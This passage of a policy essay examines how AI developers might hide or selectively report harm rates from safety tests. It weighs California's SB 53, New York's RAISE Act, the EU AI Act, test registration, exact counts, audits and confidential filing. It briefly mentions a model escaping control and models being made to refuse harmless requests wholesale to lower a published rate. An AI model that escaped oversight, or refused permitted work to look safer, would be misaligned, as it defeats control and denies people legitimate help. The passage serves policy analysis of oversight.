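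Keeping safety methods secret slows the spread of safeguards, and much of the resulting harm falls on the public. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) found that self-driving car companies similarly hold on to crash data, partly because they see safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. But keeping a method secret gives a developer little reason to hide a low harm rate. It may even give the developer more reason to publish the rate, because customers who can't inspect the method have no other way to see its advantage.

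## Can rules make developers report the whole number?

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that makes large AI developers report on the risks of their models, but none of these laws makes a developer publish a harm rate. The two American laws require summaries, while the European one lets a regulator see the underlying results.

### What the three laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish "summaries" of its assessments of catastrophic risk, of their results and of how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't define a summary, so a developer whose model helped with 3.4% of requests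 about weapons could apparently write only that it had found the risk acceptable. The legislature called for "standardized, and objective reporting" in the law's opening findings, but later sections set no test, metric or format.

Most harm rates fall outside SB 53, which focuses on catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. It does not require a developer to tell the public how often its chatbot encourages self-harm.

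A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Readers then know that something is missing, as they did with METR's report on Anthropic. But the law doesn't require developers to report the number, so one that writes only "the risk was low" hasn't redacted anything and seems to owe readers no explanation.

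SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Presenting the lowest of ten results as typical might break this rule, but leaving out a number probably would not. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the penalty.

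New York's RAISE Act copies much of this wording, including the word "summaries" and the rules on false statements, but New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for violations after the first. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that may consider further reporting or publication requirements. That office might be able to demand exact counts without a new law, but neither it nor California's authorities could demand them from every company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, so a firm that adapts such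 a model for hospitals has no duty to report.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Developers must keep technical documentation that includes their evaluation results and metrics, and the Commission's AI Office can request it. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of the most powerful models can comply. Those that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Because the samples are random, a developer can't pick the most flattering ones. The public gets only a summary with high-level descriptions of the results, and only as far as is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

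| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | since January 2026 | from January 2027 | duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What large developers publish | summaries of risk assessments and results | the same | at most a summary, under the code |
| What the regulator receives | summaries of risks from internal use | the same | evaluation results |
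| Permitted redactions | trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | the same | in public, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards; to the regulator, only what national security law requires |
| Maximum penalty, including for misleading statements | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

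The EU penalty for misleading information covers what a developer tells the regulator, not what it tells customers. Even the EU largely lets developers decide what to measure. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts don't agree on what those methods are.

The two American laws contain one tool that counts as commitment in the persuasion models. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks or face the same fines. A developer could promise in its framework to publish every harm rate exactly, and the fines would make that promise more credible. They would do the same for a promise to publish only a middle band, if it concerned catastrophic risk. The commitment is weak, though, because a developer could see a bad result and then change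 its framework, with 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

### A duty to say which tests took place

A modest reform would require developers to list the tests they ran, but not the results. In the running example with a 75% chance that the developer ran the test, a third of tested developers can hide a bad result because some silent developers have nothing to report. If the list were truthful, a developer that stayed silent about a listed test could only be hiding the result, and unravelling would lead developers to disclose their results. Developers that never ran the test would benefit too, because the audience would no longer suspect them of hiding a result.

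A list does less against other motives for silence. If a developer loses one point by publishing, a list cuts the share of tested developers that hide their result from 44% to 20%. It does almost nothing when a developer publishes only a middle band of results. For a developer that wants its rate to look like 4%, certainty about the test may widen the published band only from 2.8%–5.2% to 2.6%–5.4%. The law would have to require developers to publish the rate itself to bring out the best and worst results.

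The main objection to either duty is that it can discourage testing. Suppose a test costs the developer as much as one extra point of expected harm, and the developer doesn't know its rate beforehand. With no duty, it can test, then publish a low rate or hide a high one. Even if the audience assumes that a silent developer's rate is only 5%, the developer will find a lower rate half the time, and publishing it will make the developer look 2.5 points better on average. Testing is therefore worth 1.25 points, more than it costs, so every developer tests. Knowing this, the audience treats silence as the worst result, and every developer publishes.

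Now suppose the developer must publish the result of any test it runs. The audience's estimate will then average 5% whether or not the developer tests, because the audience can infer from a missing result that no test was run. A developer that tests loses a point and gains nothing, so in this example nobody tests, and a rule meant to inform the audience leaves it with no results.

Regulators can require the test as well as the result, as the EU does for the most powerful models, although a developer can still choose a weak test. The example also leaves out two reasons to test. Developers need test results to improve their models, and some customers, such as a hospital with a limit of 4%, won't accept an untested model. A duty to publish is therefore most likely to discourage tests that are expensive, are of little use to engineers, and cover problems that nobody outside the company worries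 about until the results come out.

A regulator can also be worse off when it watches the tests. Herresthal (2022) models a decision maker, such as a regulator, who may withdraw a product and has a higher safety standard than the agent testing it. If the regulator is inclined enough to leave the product on the market, the agent does better when it can test in secret and choose what to disclose. The regulator then also does better if the two standards are far enough apart, but worse if they are close. Presumably, an agent facing a much stricter regulator would avoid looking for problems if its tests were observed. The two agree on what to do once the facts are certain, so the regulator can benefit from even a self-interested agent's private search.

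### Registering tests in advance

A complete list of tests and their results would prevent a developer from publishing only its lowest figure. If regulators can't rely on getting a complete list, they could instead make the developer register a test before running it and publish the result, whatever it is. The result of one registered test matches the true harm rate on average, unlike the lowest of ten results.

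Rules in medicine have required researchers to register a trial's main outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when registration was required, only two (8%) did. Researchers had probably been choosing among outcomes, much as a developer might choose among tests, although other changes in medicine could explain part of the drop.

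Registration would probably work less well for AI than for drugs. A secret second drug trial would need patients, doctors and often years, while a developer can run a harm test in private in an afternoon. The developer can try many tests and register the one its model passes most easily. If the results differed only by luck, this wouldn't help the developer, as long as the registered test used new prompts. But if its model has a harm rate of 1% on requests about fraud and 8% on requests about drugs, it can register the fraud test and truthfully report 1%.

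A fixed test set, chosen by someone other than the developer, prevents that kind of selection and makes developers' results comparable. It also settles in advance what counts as harmful, so a developer can't pick the most flattering definition afterwards. The drawback is that developers then know which test to prepare for.

Any such rule also needs enforcement, since even drug trials often miss their legal deadline for reporting results.

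### Exact counts

To stop developers from pooling results, a law could require them to report both the number of harmful answers and the number of prompts. From "20 out of 500", a reader can calculate a rate of 4% and an uncertainty range of roughly 2.5% to 6%. Counts also expose small tests, because "0 out of 50" looks much less impressive than "0%".

One objection is that nobody yet knows how to put a reliable number on the risks that lawmakers worry about most. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on estimating the risk of AI-assisted attacks and loss of control. They explain that nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, so they can break an accident down into component failures and give each a probability, but no such list exists for a general-purpose AI system. One method they describe adapts nuclear risk assessment to AI and produces bands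 of risk instead of single figures. A law that demanded the exact probability of a catastrophe would get numbers that look more precise than they are.

This is a good reason to accept a range for an estimated risk, but not for a measured harm rate. A developer that gave 500 prompts to a model and counted 20 harmful answers knows both numbers, whatever it believes about catastrophes. It could publish them with a cautious verbal explanation of what they mean. In the example with many customers, the developer would also lose little by reporting fully, since the best middle-band rule did only slightly better.

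Grading errors are a better objection. A grader like MLCommons' passes some harmful answers and flags some safe ones, so "20 out of 500" may be wrong even if the developer reports the grader's count exactly. Developers could publish the grader's error rates too, but they would also have to measure those rates on answers like those in the test.

### When the number becomes a target

Once customers or regulators act on a published metric, developers will try to improve the metric as well as the model. A developer can lower its published rate by training the model on the test prompts, or on very similar ones, without making the model safer for other requests. It can also lower the rate by making the model refuse more requests of all kinds, but reporting the refusal rate for harmless requests would reveal this.

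New prompts can reveal the first. Suppose a model gives 5 harmful answers to the 500 published prompts and 20 to 500 new ones that outsiders wrote in the same way. If the two sets were equally hard for the model, a gap this large would arise by chance well under 1% of the time. The regulator could then rely only on the new test. This is expensive because someone has to keep writing prompts and checking that they are as hard as the old ones.

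A single pass mark creates a different problem. If the law only bans rates above 4%, a developer at 3.9% gains nothing from the regulator by improving its model further. A larger test is more accurate, so it lets a developer stay closer to the limit and still expect to pass. Suppose a model passes if it gives at most 20 harmful answers to 500 prompts. A developer that wants to be 95% sure of passing needs a true rate of about 2.8%. With 50,000 prompts and the same 4% limit, it needs only about 3.9%.

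This cushion disappears if the developer can try again. A model with a true rate of 5% passes a single 500-prompt test about 18% of the time. If the developer can run ten tests and submit the best result, the model passes about 86% of the time. Registration is therefore much more important with a pass mark than with an exact report. Requiring developers to report the count as well as the pass gives them a reason to go below the limit, as long as some customers prefer a lower rate.

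### Auditors and confidential filing

All of these rules rely on somebody checking what developers report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which developers publish information to clear standards and third parties evaluate their models. SB 53 adopted only part of this. It requires developers to summarise how far they involved outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to involve any. In New York, the final RAISE Act dropped a requirement for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU's code does ask signatories to use independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they can't find qualified ones.

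*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest proposal for audits. Under it, auditors would see a company's non-public information and choose their own metrics, instead of just confirming the ones the company picked. Full reports would go to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Access to a developer's internal records could solve much of the problem of selection among tests, because auditors could count the unpublished results.

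But the auditor has to know that it is seeing all the records. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels unfeasible for now. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, at which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. A developer that keeps a bad test out of its main server records might escape notice, though it would be taking a much greater legal risk than one that stays silent.

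Auditors also have an incentive to please the developers who hire them. If a developer can ask ten auditors for one test each and publish only the most favourable report, it is again choosing which test result to disclose. Brundage and colleagues therefore want disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, and standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also propose a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

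Confidential filing helps when a developer fears its rivals. If only a regulator sees the exact number, a competitor can't use it to judge whether to speed up. Confidentiality doesn't help when the developer fears the regulator, for instance because the regulator might make a very low rate compulsory. That developer wouldn't file its best results voluntarily, so filing would have to be mandatory.

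The hospital choosing a chatbot still can't see what developers report confidentially, however. California and New York both let developers file their summaries of risks from internal use confidentially, and both exempt those summaries from public-records laws. The regulator could help customers by banning the worst models or publishing results after a delay. If it does neither, customers will have to keep guessing how safe a model is from what its developer leaves out.

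Developers will object that even this much openness threatens security or trade secrets. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, answer the security objection by drawing on computer security, where most experts have long rejected the idea that hiding how a system works is enough to protect it. Secrecy can make an attack harder, but the flaw remains, and outsiders who might have found and fixed it don't know to look. The field's usual compromise is to tell the developer about a flaw first and the public later, after there has been time to fix it. That delay makes sense for a specific jailbreak but is seldom necessary for a harm rate.

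Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that regulators shouldn't take a company's trade-secret claims at face value, because secrecy can also hide choices that benefit the company at the public's expense. They write about algorithms that make decisions about people, such as loan applicants, and propose starting with error rates, which a company can disclose without revealing how the algorithm works. If those rates showed a suspicious pattern, the company would have to explain it and perhaps disclose more. A chatbot's harm rate could be used the same way. The argument is weaker for tests of dangerous capabilities, since rivals can learn from a high score how advanced the model is.

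### What happened when medical devices lost an exemption

Disclosure rules can also change what companies build. In a small example from *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), a manager chooses between trying one project and trying two. Under mandatory full disclosure, two projects are worth 5 minus a cost, K, and one is worth 4, so the manager tries both only if K is below 1. If K is between 1 and 2, the manager would have tried both without the mandate but drops one because of it. An AI developer might similarly give up an experimental version of a model to avoid publishing its early test results.

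Some evidence on this comes from medical devices. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration stopped exempting certain types of device from its reporting rules and released 6 million adverse event reports that it had previously withheld. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that the rate of innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%. This was mainly because companies responded to what they learned about their competitors' products, rather than because they could no longer hide their own problems.

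Some of the missing innovation may be a benefit if companies gave up on designs that had injured their rivals' patients, but patients lost out if companies gave up on whole types of device that they could have made safer. An AI developer that learned of a rival's high harm rate might react quite differently, for example by advertising its own lower rate.

Adverse events are also an imperfect comparison for harm rates because they happen to patients during treatment, whereas a harm rate comes from a test that the developer can often run before release. A count of adverse events also has no denominator, so a safe device that millions of people use can have more reports than a dangerous one that few people use.
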